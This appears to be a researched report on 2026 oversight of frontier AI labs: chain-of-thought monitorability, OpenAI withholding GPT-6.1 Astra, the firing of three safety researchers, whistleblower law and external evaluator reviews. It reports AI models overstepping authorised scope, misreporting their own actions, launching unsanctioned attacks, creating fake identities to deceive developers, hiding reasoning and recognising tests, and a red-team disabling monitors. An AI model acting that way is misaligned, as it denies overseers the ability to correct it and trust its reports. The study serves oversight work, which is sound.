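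Pachocki (2026) set out his own concerns in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after the release. He described chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and said the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

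Other OpenAI staff spoke publicly. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitorability there, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, although monitors that could see a model's actions as well as its reasoning still worked reliably. Micah Carroll expected monitoring to become a major limit on responsible AI development quite soon. Joshua Achiam disagreed with the premise, arguing that chain-of-thought monitoring had always been too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and that researchers should not treat keeping the chain of thought readable as a principle.

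These concerns were mostly about future models. Several outside experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. That fear is reasonable, but it gave OpenAI no specific reason to hold back the model it was about to release.

The leak is still unusual among the cases since 2024 because it reached the public before the launch. If the source was an employee, they took a considerable risk, as OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to journalists as misconduct. Achiam thought such stories should meet a very high bar, because revealing how a frontier model works helps others build one.

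The leak also led Pachocki to give a rough limit on how much hidden computation Astra does, and some critics changed their minds when they heard it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the story "very bad if true" but called the clarification "great news". Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI, thought the episode showed why labs need independent audits, since people had been arguing over a complex technical claim with almost no facts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed about audits but replied that until they exist, public argument is all there is, even if some of it is ill-informed.

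### Whether anyone alleged a breach

Nobody appears to have named a binding rule that Astra's release broke. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came closest. Before Pachocki replied, Adler wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI "seems to be violating one of the few redlines" in the industry, but he did not cite a written source for this redline.

The closest thing to a written version is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, including Pachocki and Greenblatt. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper recommended that developers build standard tests of monitorability, report the results in system cards, and consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

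OpenAI tested Astra and published unflattering results, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight those results had in the decision to release it. They might have a stronger complaint if OpenAI had knowingly given up monitorability for better performance, but Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that the company said the change was not intentional. The paper was also advice from individual researchers and did not bind their employers.

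OpenAI's own framework offered a better basis for an allegation. A critic could have argued that the monitors were not good enough for a model rated Critical for cybersecurity, because Astra could evade them. But OpenAI regards a model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and it said Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

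*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence of good alignment came from reading Astra's chain of thought. If that chain of thought now reveals less, a low number of flags is less reassuring. This is a strong objection to the evidence, but it would be hard to turn into a compliance allegation because the framework lets OpenAI judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

TNW pointed out that the EU Code of Practice required OpenAI's Model Report on Astra to include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that officials at the AI Office could assess the work themselves. Officials may learn less from these samples if the model writes down less of its reasoning. TNW did not allege that OpenAI had broken the Code. An outsider would have struggled to do so, because the report goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

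In Astra's system card, OpenAI made a new promise not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' alignment holds up. It did not name the limit, so outsiders cannot compare it with the next model's results.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal first reported on Monday 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October and could do more complex work with less help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays the Journal's report.

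Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it also went beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions.

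The two weaknesses make each other worse. People can correct a model that oversteps its instructions if it accurately reports doing so. If it misreports what it did, they have to discover the problem from its actions or its chain of thought, and OpenAI had just said that the chain of thought was becoming less informative.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but Jackson says the company plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

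In this rare case, researchers found a problem before release and reported it to someone with the power to stop the launch, who did so. But this was not a compliance allegation. Jain referred to the company's "bar" and did not say that releasing the model would have broken the Preparedness Framework. The researchers also seem to have been doing their ordinary work rather than blowing the whistle. The case shows that OpenAI's testing can stop a launch when leadership accepts the results, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if leadership wanted to go ahead.

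OpenAI's stated approach, which treats alignment as most important and monitoring as an extra layer, can explain both decisions. It allows the release of a model with better alignment results and worse monitorability, but not one with worse alignment results. But the evidence on GPT-6 Astra's alignment was less favourable than OpenAI's release statement suggested. On the day OpenAI confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results may not show how it behaves in real use.

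### Test results or outside pressure

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a time when many people wanted AI companies to slow down. The table puts the main events in order.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure on the labs | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face; more than 1,100 AI company employees sign a letter about pacing AI development | Begins pausing some training |
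| August | Senator Bernie Sanders urges the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause | Slows work on GPT-6 Astra over its hacking ability |
| 3 September | Researchers argue about Astra's monitorability | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces that he has left Anthropic | |
| 9 September | More lawmakers call for new AI rules | Backs mandatory national safety requirements |
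| 25 September | OpenAI's agents turn out to have exceeded their instructions on US government websites | Discloses the incidents and, within hours, pauses training of its latest models |
| 28 September | | Confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow the most advanced AI development. B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* attributes the letter to the summer's incidents. The signatories did not accuse any lab of breaking its own rules.

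Coxon, a researcher, had spent only four months at Anthropic and gave up his equity when he left. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, and Samuel Marks, another researcher there, publicly agreed with him while still working at the company. In 2024, only one current employee of any lab signed the Right to Warn letter by name.

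Coxon also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. The reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings by lab staff, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI, Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch", and Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on legislation about catastrophic risks. But one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Republican leaders in the House showed little urgency, and the chamber had only four more days in session before the November election.

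There are good reasons to believe that the test results influenced OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Jain named two areas in which it had got worse. The decision also hurt OpenAI, which lost a launch the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson considers the suspicion that OpenAI only wanted publicity, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

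OpenAI had also slowed down before Coxon spoke. It paused some training for two weeks after the July breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It then delayed parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing work on a model because of the model's hacking ability. Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

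These earlier pauses show that Coxon did not start OpenAI's caution, but OpenAI may still have been acting under pressure, because the breach and the employees' letter came before them. The incidents on government websites also came to light just before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had found keys for accessing Department of Education data in one incident and had posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet in another. Releasing a model more prone to exceeding its instructions would have been hard to defend a few days later.

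Not all the political pressure favoured caution. President Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting the day after the announcement. Even if OpenAI wanted to please politicians, shelving a model would not obviously have pleased those in power.

The test results probably explain why OpenAI stopped this model, but not why its standard was so strict. A model with the same scores might have passed in the spring, before the breach made unauthorised behaviour so embarrassing. The same incidents gave OpenAI good technical reasons to test more strictly and gave its critics more influence, so the effects of the technical reasons and the criticism are very hard to separate. It would help to know what the standard was, when OpenAI set it, and when the model failed. OpenAI would not have needed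 September's pressure to reach this decision if it had fixed the standard in August. If it raised the standard after 8 September, the case for outside influence would be much stronger.

It is also unclear whether the pause in training affected the release decision. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems appeared. GPT-6.1 Astra was already far enough along to have a launch date, so pausing training would not by itself have prevented its release.

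### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported, after more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions, that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic feared the companies' newest internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises the findings. Some staff accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety. Some wanted to pause training immediately, while others believed people could keep control of much stronger models.

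One of their main worries was that models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had raised this publicly in September. If he is right, a lab could run every evaluation its framework requires, get good results and still deploy a dangerous model inside the company. An employee who feared this would have a serious concern to report, even though the lab might not have broken any rule.

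After Anthropic's stock market debut that month, Dario Amodei said that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict. He said Anthropic would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control, and promised not to yield to commercial or political pressure. He and Sam Altman also defend building more powerful models by citing possible medical and scientific advances and the danger that China would overtake the United States if American companies stopped.

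These replies did not settle whether any particular internal model was safe. The reported concerns were not specific enough to require that, so a lab could respond to them with general assurances.

General warnings had some effect that autumn. They drew members of Congress who had rarely spoken about AI into the debate, and Amodei published his call for an industry slowdown after Hubinger's statement. OpenAI announced its support for mandatory rules the day after Coxon's post, although the company also had its own incidents to answer for. Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models six days after the Axios report, but no public evidence links the two.

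## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers. The Wall Street Journal named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Three weeks earlier, OpenAI staff could voice their fears about AI in public without any visible penalty. Korbak, who worked on monitorability, had written on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

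Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) shows that critics were calling the three whistleblowers that same day, a week before the three published their own account. The label fits loosely at best, because none of them had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking a particular safety rule, and they say they were simply doing their jobs. But Korbak's and Balesni's jobs included talking to outside safety organisations. Independent evaluators depend on people inside the lab to explain what they are looking at, so the dismissals could weaken outside checks even without a compliance allegation.

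### What each researcher did, and the reason each heard

The fullest account of the three cases is *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page open letter that the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published on 8 October. The private reasons below come from the researchers, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

**Tomek Korbak** co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and helped investigate why monitorability dropped in Astra-class models. When OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, he became METR's technical point of contact. He says that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but OpenAI did not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied in a post quoted in *Controversy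 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

**Mikita Balesni** was a founding member of Apollo Research, the evaluator that has tested several OpenAI models. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to broker commitments among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so he often talked with people outside OpenAI. According to Koch and his co-authors, Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

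**Jasmine Wang** co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She had earlier led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. She also coined the term "pacing". The July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, popularized it. She was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to evaluators.

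Wang says the executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

### OpenAI's public explanation

OpenAI gave one public reason for all three dismissals, saying on 1 October that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator, though the OpenAI statement it quoted did not mention an evaluator.

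On 9 October, the day after the letter appeared, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

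Korbak says OpenAI told him that METR was the reason for his dismissal, but the company's public account does not mention METR. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had several complaints about him and its head of safety mentioned only one. But OpenAI has not said which policy any of the three broke, or what information was involved.

The researchers also said they were not the source of The Information's September story about Astra's design and did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive to leak it, because the story undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard that colleagues were discussing allegations about a shared "board-level memo". They said OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had had no chance to respond to what they believed was a mistaken assumption.

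### The phones and the disappearing messages

A more specific explanation emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had chatted with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, using disappearing messages, which are deleted automatically after a chosen time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

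Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's premises and later sharply criticised Astra's design. The researchers had a professional reason to talk to him, and OpenAI could reasonably worry about what they might say.

The disappearing-message setting proves very little. Someone passing on secrets would want the messages to vanish, but so would someone who talks candidly about work and dislikes keeping a permanent record. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to show whether they contained secrets.

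The open letter does not mention Signal or Greenblatt. The researchers wrote that "at no point" did they believe they had gone outside the mandates of their jobs in dealing with external parties. Someone could honestly say this after disclosing something the company considered secret, because it is a statement about their roles and beliefs. According to Constantin, the researchers have also made the stronger claim that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders.

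### The case for OpenAI

A lab has to be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, including safety researchers. Details of how a frontier model works can help a rival or a foreign government build one, and a safety researcher who studies a model's reasoning may know as much about its design as the engineers. If good intentions excused a leak, every employee with strong views about AI could decide alone which secrets to keep.

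OpenAI also had reasons to be nervous that autumn. Someone had told The Information about Astra's design a month earlier. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Neither event implicates the three researchers, but a company in that position would probably not ignore unexplained private chats with an outside critic.

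Being METR's contact did not entitle Korbak to tell it everything. OpenAI could reasonably have wanted METR to see records of the models' behaviour without learning how the company had built them. If he did disclose too much, OpenAI might be unable to prove it publicly without revealing the same confidential information.

The claim that OpenAI fired them for speaking out also has a weakness, because OpenAI does not appear to have dismissed many others who did the same. Hundreds of their colleagues signed the letter on pacing, and several expressed concern about monitorability under their own names. If OpenAI wanted to punish public criticism, something else must explain why it chose these three. Close contact with outside safety groups and mishandling information are two possible reasons.

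### The case for the researchers

The researchers' best argument is that the Hugging Face investigation was without precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". OpenAI says its policies were clear. A general rule against disclosing sensitive information may well have been clear, but Korbak could not have learned from it which facts METR needed for the work OpenAI had invited it to do.

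Suppose an evaluator reading a model's records asks an employee why the model wrote down so little of its reasoning. An honest answer might reveal a secret about the model's design, but if the employee refuses to answer, the evaluator may reach the wrong conclusion. He could ask a manager first, but doing so each time would greatly slow an investigation that raises dozens of such questions a day. If the company decides weeks later that one answer revealed too much and dismisses him, his successor will answer as few questions as possible.

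OpenAI benefited from this openness. When Greg Casar asked the company about its security in August, it cited the assessments by METR and Redwood Research as independent research, as Casar noted in his follow-up letter. On 12 September Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. OpenAI also signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with outside evaluators. By Koch's account, it signed two days before the dismissals.

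OpenAI's handling of the dismissals is hard to defend even if it was right about the violations. A need for secrecy explains why it told the public so little. But the three researchers already knew whatever they had allegedly leaked, so secrecy doesn't explain why Korbak received no written reason or why nobody asked them about the memo. Wang's case is the most puzzling because, if her account is accurate, she reported her own mistake within minutes, which is what a company that cares about security should want its staff to do.

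None of this establishes that the researchers followed the rules. The letter is strongest on Wang because it includes details that OpenAI could easily contradict if they were false, such as her requests to IT. It is more guarded about Korbak, saying that he "made every effort" to follow the policies and did his best to handle a sensitive task with care. Balesni's account confirms that he sent materials to outsiders, and he and OpenAI could honestly disagree about whether he removed enough from them.

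Three documents would largely settle the matter: the policy as it stood in August, any instructions Korbak received about METR, and OpenAI's record of what it believes each person disclosed. It would also help to know whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs.

### What the researchers asked for

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. They wanted the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and did not ask for their jobs back. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.

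They also wanted OpenAI and other labs to stop any development that would further reduce monitorability for as long as the labs rely on it for safety. This is much stricter than OpenAI's promise in Astra's system card, which allows some further decline up to a limit it doesn't specify. Under the stricter rule, an employee could compare the next model's monitorability with Astra's and allege a breach if it had fallen.

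Finally, they asked OpenAI to reaffirm its open culture and set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. This would take the company little effort. It could list the subjects that staff may discuss with an evaluator, name someone who can approve exceptions quickly, and provide a channel that keeps a record. OpenAI would then find it easier to prove a real leak, and staff would no longer need private chats to answer an evaluator in time.

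OpenAI replied publicly with its statement of 9 October. The three bodies do not appear to have published any response of their own.

### Whether SB 53 would protect them

California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so an unfair dismissal is not necessarily illegal. To win under SB 53, the researchers would have to show that they made a protected report and that it contributed to their dismissal.

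All three probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since their work was to assess or manage the risks of OpenAI's models. The harder questions are what they reported and to whom. The law does not protect reports to an independent evaluator, even one the lab brought in.

| Version of the facts | Would SB 53 protect them? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They gave model designs to Greenblatt | Almost certainly not | He is not a protected recipient, and a model's design is not by itself a report of danger or lawbreaking |
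| Korbak told METR more than OpenAI wanted, while doing his job | Probably not | METR is not a protected recipient either |
| Wang opened an executive's email by accident and reported it | No | She reported a problem with her access, not a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 |
| Balesni warned executives that unmonitorable models posed a specific catastrophic danger, and OpenAI fired him partly for that | Possibly | Executives are protected recipients, but he would have to show that the danger was specific and substantial |
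| OpenAI used its information rules as a pretext to punish safety reports the three had made to their managers | Yes, if the reports met the law's conditions | OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway |

The researchers' own account gives them little legal help. They say they were doing approved work with outsiders and broke no rules. If so, they were not reporting wrongdoing to anyone the law recognises. They would have a stronger case if they could point to a particular warning they gave a manager. Balesni has said he thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term business interests, but he has not publicly identified such a warning.

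If one of the researchers did find a qualifying report, OpenAI could cite the disappearing messages as its real reason for the dismissal. The researchers could then ask how many other employees used the same setting and whether the company had checked their phones too.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the EU's Code of Practice and the proposed federal bill all fail to cover reports to evaluators. An employee who reports a suspected breach to the Attorney General is therefore much better protected than one who reports it to an on-site evaluator, who is far more likely to understand it.

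None of the three appears to have brought a legal claim by early December 2026, and METR does not appear to have commented publicly on the dismissals.

### The House Democrats' letter

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals and the company's security incidents. They asked him 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. Among other things, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

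The answers to these questions would supply most of the missing facts. But the lawmakers also took a side by describing the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". OpenAI disputes that reason, and it does not match the one Wang says she was given.

They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place. The whistleblower promise could fill the gap in SB 53 if it covered evaluators. OpenAI would still need to define safety information, since a model's design can be both a trade secret and the reason the model is hard to monitor.

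OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by early December, and a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel one. OpenAI did answer Casar's August letter about the Hugging Face breach, but he then wrote that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). If OpenAI now gives outsiders less access, the next investigation will be even narrower.

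### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported her dismissal in February, and Tech Brew (2026) summarised the dispute. She had opposed a planned mode that would let ChatGPT hold adult conversations, and had raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, an allegation she denies.

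Beiermeister's objection was closer to an early check than anything the three researchers are known to have done, because she raised it inside the company about a product that had not yet launched. Yet the researchers' dismissals in October may do more to discourage other staff. If OpenAI's accounts of both cases are true, employees can safely object to a product as long as they treat colleagues properly, but they still have to work out how much they may tell an evaluator, and they can lose their jobs if they guess wrong.

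OpenAI had dismissed safety staff before for allegedly leaking confidential information. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov on those grounds (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner has said that the company also objected to his conversations with outsiders about AI policy, which he considered normal at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni now say much the same about their own outside contacts.

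With these three, OpenAI has dismissed five current or former safety researchers in two and a half years, each over the handling of information. Wang told her former colleagues that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Five cases are too few to establish a pattern of retaliation without a count of the other employees OpenAI fired for leaks. Safety staff may also break confidentiality rules more often than other employees because they deal with outsiders more.

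### Evidence on retaliation and deterrence

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often employees expose wrongdoing and what happens to them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the SEC did. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

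The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. Fraud is illegal and often leaves financial records that an investigator can check, while a lab's staff may disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is sufficient. Someone who exposes fraud against the government can also earn a large reward, but SB 53 offers none. The economists found that employees revealed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are common.

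The 82% figure is based on the employees' own allegations and leaves out people who stayed anonymous or whose employers quietly fixed the problem, so it is not the chance that an employee who reports a concern to a manager will suffer for it. Most of these frauds also came to light after they had done their damage, whereas an early check has to work before a release.

Direct evidence of deterrence at OpenAI is limited. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the communications around their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They probably still hear from people at the company, but they also have a motive to think the damage is serious. Nobody has published surveys of OpenAI staff from before and after October.

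Axios's November report on fears about unreleased models shows that staff were still speaking out. But in September, OpenAI researchers had been posting such fears under their own names. If the dismissals made people switch from open criticism to anonymous interviews, outsiders would still hear that something was wrong but would find it harder to judge who was speaking and what that person had seen.

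## Independent reviewers with access before release

An independent evaluator with early access to a lab could avoid the main problems of both whistleblowers and watchdog groups, because it would see unpublished evidence and could talk to the people who advise on releases. But labs have often brought evaluators in late or withheld the information they need to judge compliance.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

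In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. An attacker could train such a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI could not withdraw it or add safeguards, so an outside review had to come before release to be of much use.

OpenAI planned to simulate an attacker by retraining the larger model to comply with unsafe requests and giving it extra practice in biology and hacking. It would then test whether this version reached the High level in its Preparedness Framework. After a trial on an older model, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method. The reviewers received a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers.

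According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. METR (2025) had submitted 17. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as only partly addressed.

The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA among four biology tests, so a model's rating might depend on it. At METR's urging, OpenAI checked the test more carefully and reran every model on a corrected version, because the old one had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also trained the attacking model on similar problems and added a new test based on unpublished procedures. The retrained model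 still scored below the experts on both tests, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not meet the threshold for a High rating.

The review therefore produced better evidence for a decision that OpenAI would probably have made anyway. It does not show what the company would have done if the new tests had gone badly.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied, reasonably, that the test measured something its other tests did not. Without ProtocolQA, even o3 would still not have outperformed the experts on every biology test, because it also fell short of them on the new one.

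METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first said it makes a "holistic" judgement, then that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not show METR the thresholds or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore help measure the model's capabilities, but could not check whether OpenAI had applied its own rule correctly.

OpenAI had also kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations on testing that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the models.

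### Anthropic's sabotage report

Later that year, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

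At Anthropic, METR saw far more than it had at OpenAI. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists an unredacted draft of the report, a critical review by an Anthropic team, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a key threshold for autonomy. METR could also question staff in writing and on calls.

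METR began by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought, since a model penalised for this may learn to hide them. Anthropic initially answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with only the published report would have had no reason to doubt the original answer.

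Another question on the list was whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. A year later, a leak made the same question about OpenAI's Astra public. A reviewer can raise it routinely and in confidence, without anyone breaking company rules.

To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked the company to let staff read them, so that anyone who knew they were wrong could object, and got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic said it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage.

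METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident about some of the reasons. It argued that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad aims without writing anything down, and might recognise a test without saying so. Either would weaken the alignment tests Anthropic relied on. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, of which three significant and nine minor remained after Anthropic's revisions.

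METR's review could not have affected the release of Opus 4. METR formally began it on 20 August 2025, 90 days after customers got the model, and published it on 28 October. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations, so it did not break a promise by being late.

### Reviews in 2026

The problem recurred with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. METR reviewed a sabotage report dated 11 February and published its assessment a month later. METR (2026) says Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

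METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers working before release don't have that evidence, so they have to draw firmer conclusions from the lab's own tests or accept more uncertainty. METR thought several of Anthropic's supporting arguments were weak without further experiments, and those arguments would have mattered more before launch.

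Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the outside evaluator METR (2026) tested the final model and a version without its usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR published its findings on 26 June. Less than three weeks later, Sol and an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on what surrounds the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. An evaluator with access only to the finished model cannot check this.

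For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to its systems. Acting as a misbehaving model might, the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would also read their planning. Still, Anthropic learned of a weakness in its monitors before a model had exploited it.

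### Reviews of whether a lab follows its own rules

All these evaluators were mainly assessing risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of review, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its safety framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. Anthropic has a yearly outside review of this kind.

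The paper considers six types of reviewer, including law firms and security auditors. AI evaluators such as METR understand the models but have no experience of compliance reviews, while the large accounting firms have the opposite problem. The authors therefore suggest that an accounting firm could lead the review and hire an evaluator to help. (One of the authors works at METR, which could get some of this work.)

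They set out three versions that a company could choose from or combine:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
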